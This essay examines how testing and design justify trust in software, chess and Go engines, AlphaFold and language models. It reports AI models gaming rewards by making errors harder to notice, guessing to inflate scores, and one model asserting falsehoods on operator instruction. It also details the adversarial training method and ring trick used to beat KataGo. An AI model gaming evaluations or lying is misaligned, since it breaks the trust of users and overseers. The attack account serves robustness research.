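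Finding and fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after testers had seen 40 failures. Raising it to 1,054 units, less than four times as long, took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the old version's record does not fully apply to the new one.

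The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through the whole set without giving one as a model that does so 1% of the time. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, and the test hardly helps to tell the two apart.

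Kaur suggests making such tests more discriminating instead of longer. Suppose an attack by skilled testers works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the unsafe model mishandles 0.1% of ordinary requests and the safe one 0.05%, getting equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 ordinary requests in a row without an error.

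### What engineers add to testing

Engineers also rely on evidence about the design. A bridge builder can make a beam twice as strong as necessary, and a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of this safety margin, because a program can handle two similar inputs correctly and fail on one between them. Engineers can still keep a design simple and close to one that has worked.

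Developers can also use a method with a good record, but such records are short. Someone who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed in all n attempts should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, that is about 92%.

The guidelines for certifying airliner software prescribed good practice rather than a numerical limit on errors, because no available method could show that a program met such a limit. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers using a major safety standard still disagreed about how reliable its recommended practices make a system.

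Another approach is to have separate teams each write their own version of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then establish the reliability of each version with a feasible number of tests and calculate the reliability of the combined system.

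In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on the same million random inputs. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of these, eight versions failed. Several students had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

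Versions can fail together even without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independent failures of two versions would coincide on one input in a million. But the two versions fail together on a tenth of a tenth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ make an error together:

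p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, ρ is only about 0.1, but joint failures are a hundred times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI systems that write code. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many versions used the circle that passes through three points when they should have used the smallest circle that contains them.

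Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs, while a group of three deciding by majority failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. In most of these, at least two of the three members had never failed, so they could outvote the third whatever it did. Voting does not protect against a mistake that two of the three share.

A majority vote of language models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. When models were wrong about a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Measuring how often pairs of models fail together may understate how often all of them do. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026)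 found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs.

Testing cannot show that very reliable versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

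Littlewood later worked with the computer scientist John Rushby on a design that avoids some of this difficulty. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the design, which combines a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. Suppose the main system fails one time in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is then at most one in a million. Hard inputs do not invalidate this calculation, because a backup without faults handles them too. But the 1% is a judgement about the design, and no test can measure it directly.

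A proof that the backup's code is correct could support that judgement. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real machine or its surroundings. They also complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often properties engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### Six games against Kasparov

Deep Blue won two games of the 1997 match, drew three and lost one, so it scored 3½ out of 6, or 58%. We can estimate how much of this could be luck from how much the results varied. The squared difference between a game's result and the average of 0.583 is 0.174 for a win, 0.007 for a draw and 0.340 for the loss. The mean over the six games is 0.118, and its square root, 0.34, is the typical variation in one game. Dividing that by √6 gives a standard error of 0.14 for the average.

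The match alone does not show that Deep Blue was a better player than Kasparov. A rough 95% range for its true expected score against him runs from 31% to 86%, which means it could have been anywhere from about 140 rating points weaker to about 310 points stronger. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ in a six-game match.

Even this calculation gives the record too much weight, because it treats the games as independent trials of one machine. Deep Blue's team changed its weights between games, and earlier events in the match affected Kasparov. If he had drawn game 2 instead of resigning, and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Deep Blue would have had to score 58% over about 65 games to rule out equal strength.

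*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)*, a computer chess ranking report, gives the modern engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 3827, plus or minus 3, from 6,300 games. That is 1,050 times as many as in the 1997 match, so the standard error is about 32 times smaller. Even 6,300 games are barely enough to separate Stockfish from the next engine, Reckless, at 3821.

Stockfish's developers need even longer records to detect small improvements. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) lists a 139,242-game test of one change to the program. The new version won 36,650 games, lost 36,248 and drew the rest. It scored 50.14%, a gain of about one rating point.

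### What the arithmetic assumes

Before the main experiment, each of the 27 missile programs had to pass 200 random tests. By the rule of three, their failure rates should have been below about 1.5%. The rule held, as the worst program later failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%. This was to be expected because both sets of inputs were random, a trusted program identified the wrong answers, and each program was tested on new cases. Records from ordinary use often lack at least one of these features.

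A record covers only the mix of cases that produced it, which is why more scans from the new scanner would lower the scan-reading program's success rate. A good average can also hide a very high failure rate in a rare class. Suppose a program has handled 10,000 cases with 100 errors:

| Type of case | Cases | Errors | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Rare | 200 | 60 | 30% |
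| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The program is right 99% of the time overall but fails on nearly a third of the rare cases. A random test of 300 cases would include only about six rare ones, and the program has a 12% chance of getting all six right. To bring the upper limit for rare cases down to 1%, a tester would need 300 of them without a failure, and would have to draw about 15,000 cases at random to find that many. It is much cheaper to look for rare cases deliberately, provided someone knows which kinds to look for. (Deciding which kind a new case belongs to is the generality problem again.)

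The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a share d of failures, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). If half go unnoticed, for example, 300 apparently successful trials support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. If nobody would notice a failure, the record supports no limit. Knight and Leveson criticise earlier experiments that could miss failures because they counted an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed on it. Faster computers now allow far more simulated tests than in 1993, but Littlewood and Strigini say that this shifts the doubt to the simulator and to whatever decides which answers are right.

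Finally, the test cases must be ones that nobody used to build or choose the program. A program that stored the answers to 300 test questions would pass all 300 and might fail on everything else. Choosing among programs has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a company tests 20 programs that each fail 1% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If the company buys a program that passed and judges it by its clean record, it will overestimate how reliable the program is. A new set of trials would correct this.

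### How reliable does a machine need to be?

In the example of the 10,000 cases, the program's owner can estimate the total number of errors from the average accuracy of 99%, but a person with a rare case needs to know the accuracy for such cases, which is 70%. Worst-case accuracy matters even more when an opponent chooses the cases, because the opponent can look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, as amateur Go players did against the powerful program KataGo.

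Calibrated confidence scores help the owner decide which answers to check, but only if the scores differ between answers. Suppose the program gives 10,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If it reports 99% confidence in every answer, it is well calibrated overall, but the owner can't tell where the errors are likely to be. If it reports 70% for the 200 rare cases and 99.6% for the common ones, it is just as accurate and also well calibrated, and the owner can find about 60 of the 100 errors by checking only the rare cases.

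Whether this is worth doing depends on what errors and checks cost. If a check costs c and an undetected error costs L, accepting an answer unchecked is cheaper when its chance of being wrong is below c/L. Suppose a check costs £5 and catches every error, and an undetected error costs £1,000. The threshold is 0.5%. Accepting everything would cost £100,000 in errors, and checking everything would cost £50,000. Checking only the rare cases would cost £1,000 and leave 40 errors, for a total of £41,000.

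If an error cost £5 million instead, the threshold would be one in a million, and it would take 3 million trials without a failure to show that the program met it. The number of uses matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to estimate how many failures to expect. A rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million requests, though it may seem negligible to a single user.

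If engineers cannot show that software is reliable enough, they can design the system to depend on it less. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that never let a safety analysis assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible, and separate safety mechanisms can reduce the remaining risk. By 2011, however, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

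## Which reasons for trusting a chess engine hold for trained networks?

People can trust a chess engine without understanding how it scores a position, because they know its rules, its goal and how it searches. They know the same things about KataGo, a Go program, but it lost repeatedly to an opponent that most amateurs could beat. Few of these reasons for trust apply to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so trust in it depends mainly on blind tests and on its own estimates of where it may be wrong.

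Five things support trust in a chess engine. The rules are exact, so a program can list every legal move and recognise checkmate. The developers write the goal into the program. They can see which lines the search followed. The result of a game settles who was right. And developers can run as many test games between engines as they like.

| | Deep Blue | Current chess engines | KataGo | AlphaFold |
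|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few, from chemistry |
| Goal written in by the makers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a target for training |
| Search that people can inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What settles who was right | The game's result | The game's result | The game's result | A laboratory experiment |
| Number of tests | Dozens of games | Over 100,000 games for one small change | 2 million rating games | Fewer than 100 proteins in the 2020 contest |

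### Chess engines that learn to score

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions much as Deep Blue did. Its release notes describe the old evaluation function as a set of chess concepts "handcrafted by experts", and the new one as a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Against its predecessor, Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

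The makers of chess engines no longer decide how the engines should evaluate positions. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, which learned mostly by playing against itself. Someone who uses Leela to check Stockfish's evaluation may therefore miss mistakes that the two engines share.

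Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) describe the network that AlphaZero uses in its search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). AlphaZero learned to produce both by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had preferred.

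To choose a move, the program runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet scored. At every step, it takes the move with the highest total of

average score so far + P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that went on to this move. (A slowly growing factor also multiplies the second term, which is set to 1 here.) Suppose that there are three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations:

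| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Average score | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| B | 19.9% | 15 | 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.174 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The next simulation begins with A. If it reaches a position that the network scores at −0.6, A's average drops only from 0.10 to 0.092. In Deep Blue's search, one strong reply could determine a move's value. Here the program has to return to that reply many times before the average reflects the danger. It normally returns often enough, because it also uses this formula to choose the opponent's moves, from the opponent's side. At the end it plays the move it tried in the most simulations.

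The program does not try move C at all, and if A's average stays at 0.10, it will not do so until it has run about 12,000 simulations. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that researchers used to the older method found this kind of search upsetting, because they had learned to try every move in case a harmless-looking one led to a deep attack. The network therefore affects both which moves the search tries and how it scores the resulting positions, so a blind spot in the network can harm both.

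Stockfish uses its network more conservatively. Like Deep Blue, it works back from the ends of lines by taking the highest and lowest scores, but the scores come from the network instead of a hand-written formula. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searched more than 500 million positions a second.

In both designs, the search corrects many of the network's errors. Zahavy and colleagues put AlphaZero's rating about 1,000 points lower when it plays the network's preferred move without searching. When a line reaches checkmate, the rules determine the score, so nobody has to trust the network's estimate.

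So being able to read an engine's scoring rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 game in which the engine Rybka, whose evaluation people had written, was ahead in material in a locked position. It eventually made a bad move to avoid a draw, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won. Klein also describes how Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves, hoping to program a correction. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that." Some chess knowledge is hard to put into words, but a network can learn it from examples.

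The drawback is that a person can't read the learned score as a list of reasons. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tried to reproduce Stockfish's old hand-written score from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. Positions in which White could take Black's queen were among the worst mismatches. Stockfish's function didn't need to account for the capture, because its search would follow it anyway, whereas AlphaZero's network seemed to have included it in its estimate.

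### What chess engines still get wrong

Because chess has exact rules, we can detect an engine's mistake without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela's scores before and after forced moves in 400,000 positions. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning, so the two scores should agree. They differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 6.3% of cases, and by more than 0.25 in about 200 positions.

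Rotating or reflecting the board should not matter either if there are no pawns and no castling, but in one example it changed the estimated chance of winning by 69%. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force mate.

Leela searched only 400 positions per move in these tests. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but a program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Passing these checks would not show that Leela's scores are right, because an engine that called every position a draw would also be perfectly consistent.

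Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on positions that people had composed or collected to confuse engines. Many were fortresses, in which the side with more pieces can't break through. A smaller version of AlphaZero, with a million simulations for each position, solved under 4% of a set of 53. In one drawn position, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, the network alone estimated a win and the search changed this to a loss.

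AlphaZero solved 96% of these puzzles after practising with games that started from the same positions, without being told the answers. It had failed before because its earlier games against itself hardly ever led to such positions. Practice on one Penrose position carried over poorly to another.

Stockfish's developers report that version 18, from January 2026, judges fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* explains why improvement was slow. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of games against the existing version, and fortresses are rare in those games. These tests made the engine strong, but its developers had little reason to fix a weakness that beginners can see. This hardly matters for winning games, but anyone who uses the engine to judge a composed study should check whether the stronger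 side can make progress.

### How trained opponents beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program first released in 2019, learned the game much as AlphaZero learned chess. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network to beat KataGo. They used KataGo's own training method with two changes. First, the new network played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the new network did. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but did not use its weights.

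A beginner loses every game to KataGo and so learns little about how to win. The attackers therefore started with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and then gradually let KataGo search more.

Their first adversary exploited the rule for ending a game. KataGo would pass when it had practically won but a few hopeless enemy stones remained in its territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would agree to remove such stones, but the computer rules KataGo was trained under count them, so KataGo got no points for that territory and lost. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search. The attackers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

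So they trained another adversary against the corrected program. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the uncorrected KataGo with 4,096 simulations a move, which plays well above the level of the best humans. Even with 10 million simulations a move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

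The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. So if player A is better than B, and B is better than C, A may still lose to C. People assume otherwise whenever they judge a player by a single rating.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of each of these games, then reversed its estimate shortly before losing the ring, often just one move before. At 4,096 simulations it won fewer than 3% of the games. Its confidence may be well calibrated in ordinary games, but it was no guide to the result here. More search helped a little, but as long as the network scored the ring as safe, most of the lines searched did not reveal the danger.

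One of the attackers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. On a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone unconnected with the research. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the strategy on several other leading Go programs.

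KataGo had all five supports listed at the start, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in that time. Suppose a position that exposes it comes up once in 10 million ordinary games. The games from KataGo's public training run, about 95 million by 2026, would then include only nine or ten examples. But an opponent who knows the trick can create such a position in nearly every game.

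### Can anyone fix KataGo?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from the dangerous kind of position. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's later networks, which had received more training of this kind. For the second, they trained another copy through nine rounds of attack and defence, adding each new adversary's games to its training data. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that relates every part of the board to every other part. KataGo's developer had suspected that the older type of network, which combines information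 from small neighbourhoods of the board, might evaluate large rings badly.

| Target | Simulations per move | Games won by the adversary | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, some practice | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
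| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder. Against the network from December 2023, for example, the adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move, according to the game collection *Adversarial policies in Go*. The version trained over nine rounds nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of that version's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations a move.

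Most of the new attacks still used a ring, with a different shape or a different group inside it. A human player sees these as the same trick and defends against them all the same way. One attack used a different trick. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones in a line of play that relied on capturing one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. KataGo's network receives the moves forbidden by that rule as part of its input.

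The vision transformer failed too, so the older type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits the other's mistakes.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's website lists stronger ones from March and April 2026, ranked using about 2 million rating games. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo's networks have played only each other. This is a serious limitation for judging the weakness with rings, because games among these networks won't reveal a mistake they all make. A buyer concerned about deliberate attacks would need to see the 2026 networks tested against newly trained adversaries.

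A match in July 2026 tested KataGo's ordinary strength. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports that the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo lost the first of three games badly and won the other two. Shin had a great deal of help. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that he began each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early and then protected his lead, a conventional plan that did not involve rings.

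The newspaper adds that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent is almost certain that the AI has an answer ready, so strong players avoid fighting it. Kasparov reasoned the same way about Deep Blue, and in ordinary games this reasoning is usually right. But the ring attack works only because KataGo leaves a group in danger without having an answer, and a player who always assumed it had one would never have discovered this.

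Wang and colleagues' result shows that a determined amateur can beat a program even when it has exact rules, a clear goal, a visible search and millions of games. They acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result does not show that Stockfish has a similar flaw.

### AlphaFold's blind tests

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, or residues, which folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to know the shape because it affects what the protein does, but finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the residues and from similar chains in other species. It learned from shapes that laboratories had already determined.

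A laboratory can settle whether AlphaFold's prediction is right by measuring the protein's shape. But no rule book lists the legal shapes, and AlphaFold does not search through alternatives in a way that a person could follow.

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Its organisers collect the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured shapes. No team can have trained its program on these shapes, and the people who measure them have no stake in any program.

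The main CASP score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one, count the share of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and average the four shares. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two joined carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) If the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results.

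CASP was a much better test than a developer's own figures, but it covered fewer than 100 proteins, all of which laboratories had managed to measure. Proteins that are hard to measure may also be hard to predict, and a good average score gives little information about them.

### When is a prediction good enough?

AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy for each residue, on another scale from 0 to 100. Its makers call a score above 90 very high confidence, 70 to 90 confident, 50 to 70 low, and anything less very low. The score is a forecast of how well the distances between a residue and its neighbours would match a measured structure, not the probability that the residue is in the right place.

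A confidence score for each residue is more helpful to the user than a single accuracy figure, because it shows which parts of a prediction to doubt. In 2021, DeepMind and its partners published predictions for nearly all human proteins. About 36% of the residues had very high confidence, and another 22% were in the next band. Many of the low scores belong to stretches of protein with no fixed shape, so a low score can itself be informative.

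The score covers only each residue's surroundings. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold can predict the shape of both parts accurately but place them wrongly relative to each other. A separate output estimates this kind of error, so a user who looks only at the score will miss it.

In "AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination" (2023), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's most confident predictions with maps made directly from X-ray measurements, because a published structure is partly a scientist's interpretation of those measurements. Many predictions matched the maps very closely. But errors in predictions made with very high confidence were still about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about 10% of these predictions had errors serious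 enough to make the affected parts useless for detailed work such as designing drugs.

Whether a 10% chance of a serious error is acceptable depends on the use. Suppose a laboratory can measure a structure for £20,000, and designing a drug around a wrong structure would waste £2 million. The measurement is worth paying for if the chance of a serious error is above 1%, so it is well worth paying for at 10%. A biologist who only wants to know roughly what kind of protein a gene produces, or where to cut the protein for the next experiment, can usually accept a confident prediction, because a wrong detail would matter little.

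Terwilliger and colleagues advise confirming structural details by experiment, especially where the protein interacts with something the prediction left out. The 2020 version of AlphaFold did not include drugs, metal ions or other small molecules that can change a protein's shape. Its makers also warned that they had not validated it for predicting the effects of mutations. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with many other molecules. It still sometimes breaks simple rules of chemistry, for instance by producing the mirror image of a molecule, but software can check for such errors without an experiment.

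Predictions also make experiments easier. X-ray measurements leave out some of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and crystallographers often fill the gap with an initial guess from AlphaFold. The measurements then show where the guess was wrong. Crystallographers only need to trust the process enough to start from its guess, because they check the guess afterwards.

Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's weaknesses, but natural proteins aren't selected to expose AlphaFold's. A designer, however, might have a program try millions of invented sequences and keep those with the highest confidence scores. That search would favour any sequence for which AlphaFold gives a wrong structure a high score, so its record on natural proteins would be a poor guide, and the designer should make the protein and measure its structure.

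### Goals known by design and goals inferred from behaviour

Deep Blue's makers could find out what its moves were meant to achieve by reading the program. This is partly true of AlphaZero and KataGo, because people wrote the code that scores a finished game and the code that picks the move the search favours. KataGo's makers know that it selects moves for a high estimated chance of winning. This was still true during the ring attack, when the program followed an estimate that was wrong.

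Nobody wrote the rule that produces the estimate. The makers chose predicting the winner as the training target, and the training procedure adjusted the network until it predicted well in the games it practised on. Many different rules would have done equally well in those games. Tseng and colleagues think KataGo learned a way of judging whether a group is in danger that works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that form a ring.

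If a network picks actions directly, with no search around it, the same uncertainty extends to its aim. In "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. They had rewarded the network for getting the coin, but going right had earned the same rewards during training.

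A long record from the original levels could not have revealed this. A network that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end behave identically there, so no number of successes changes the odds between the two explanations. Suppose that, with the coin moved, a coin-seeker would miss it in 10% of levels and a right-seeker in 90%. A single miss then multiplies the odds in favor of the second explanation by nine. But someone has to think of moving the coin, whereas Deep Blue's makers could rule out the wrong aim before the first game.

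Researchers can also look inside a network for evidence of what it has learned. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a Leela network with about 109 million adjustable numbers to find out how far ahead it looks without any search. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed a ring. A few groups of numbers in the 26th layer reacted very differently, and practice against the attack changed the same groups. This shows roughly where in the network the problem lies, but not what rule the network follows there or how to correct it. By contrast, when a grandmaster found a weakness in Deep Blue, the team could look for the feature responsible and change its weight.

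## When can a language model's answer be accepted unchecked?

A reader can reasonably accept a language model's answer unchecked if someone has measured how often the model is right about questions of that kind and the reader can tolerate the errors it still makes. Fluency and confidence alone are weak evidence that an answer is correct, because developers train language models partly on whether their answers seem right to people.

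### What training rewards

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model processes a vast amount of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next, whether or not the text is true. If a fifth of the pages that name Australia's capital call it Sydney, a perfect predictor will give Sydney a 20% chance.

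In the second stage, the model writes whole answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. If the question is a sum or a programming task, an automatic test can set the reward. For most other questions, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, so it can score far more answers than people could read.

A wrong answer receives the full reward if it passes the test or the person judging it thinks it is right. So a model can increase its reward either by being right more often or by making mistakes that are harder to notice.

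The second stage can also damage calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The two matched closely after the first stage but noticeably less well after the second.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that models good at predicting text should sometimes hallucinate even if every sentence in their training text is true.

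Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from anything else. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%, because species caught once indicate how many the naturalist has missed. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the text probably omits many others. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model with well-calibrated probabilities will invent such facts at a rate close to that 20%.

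This result applies to the first stage of training, and a model could still learn to answer "I don't know" in the second. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to produce models that guess.

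Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the existing tests, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the others still rewarding guesses. A test could announce that mistakes lose points. If it wants answers only from models that are more than t confident, it should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 75%, that is 3 points:

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score with no deduction | Average score with 3 points off for a mistake |
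|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Saying "I don't know" scores 0, so under the new rule guessing pays only above 75%.

When the paper came out, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its own models on a set of hard factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. By the usual scoring, the older model was slightly better. But if we count only the questions each model answered, the newer one was right 46% of the time and the older one 24%.

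Rescoring can reduce guessing only if a model's internal estimate of its chances of being correct is roughly accurate. It also requires questions with known answers, so it doesn't directly help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

### What the developers report now

Current models differ in how readily they guess, and a newer model is not always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did when working without reference material. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, about half of the extra answers were wrong.

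The same document says that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a company that builds on the model tells it to assert something false, it complies more often if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. So a user's trust in the model should depend partly on who set it up.

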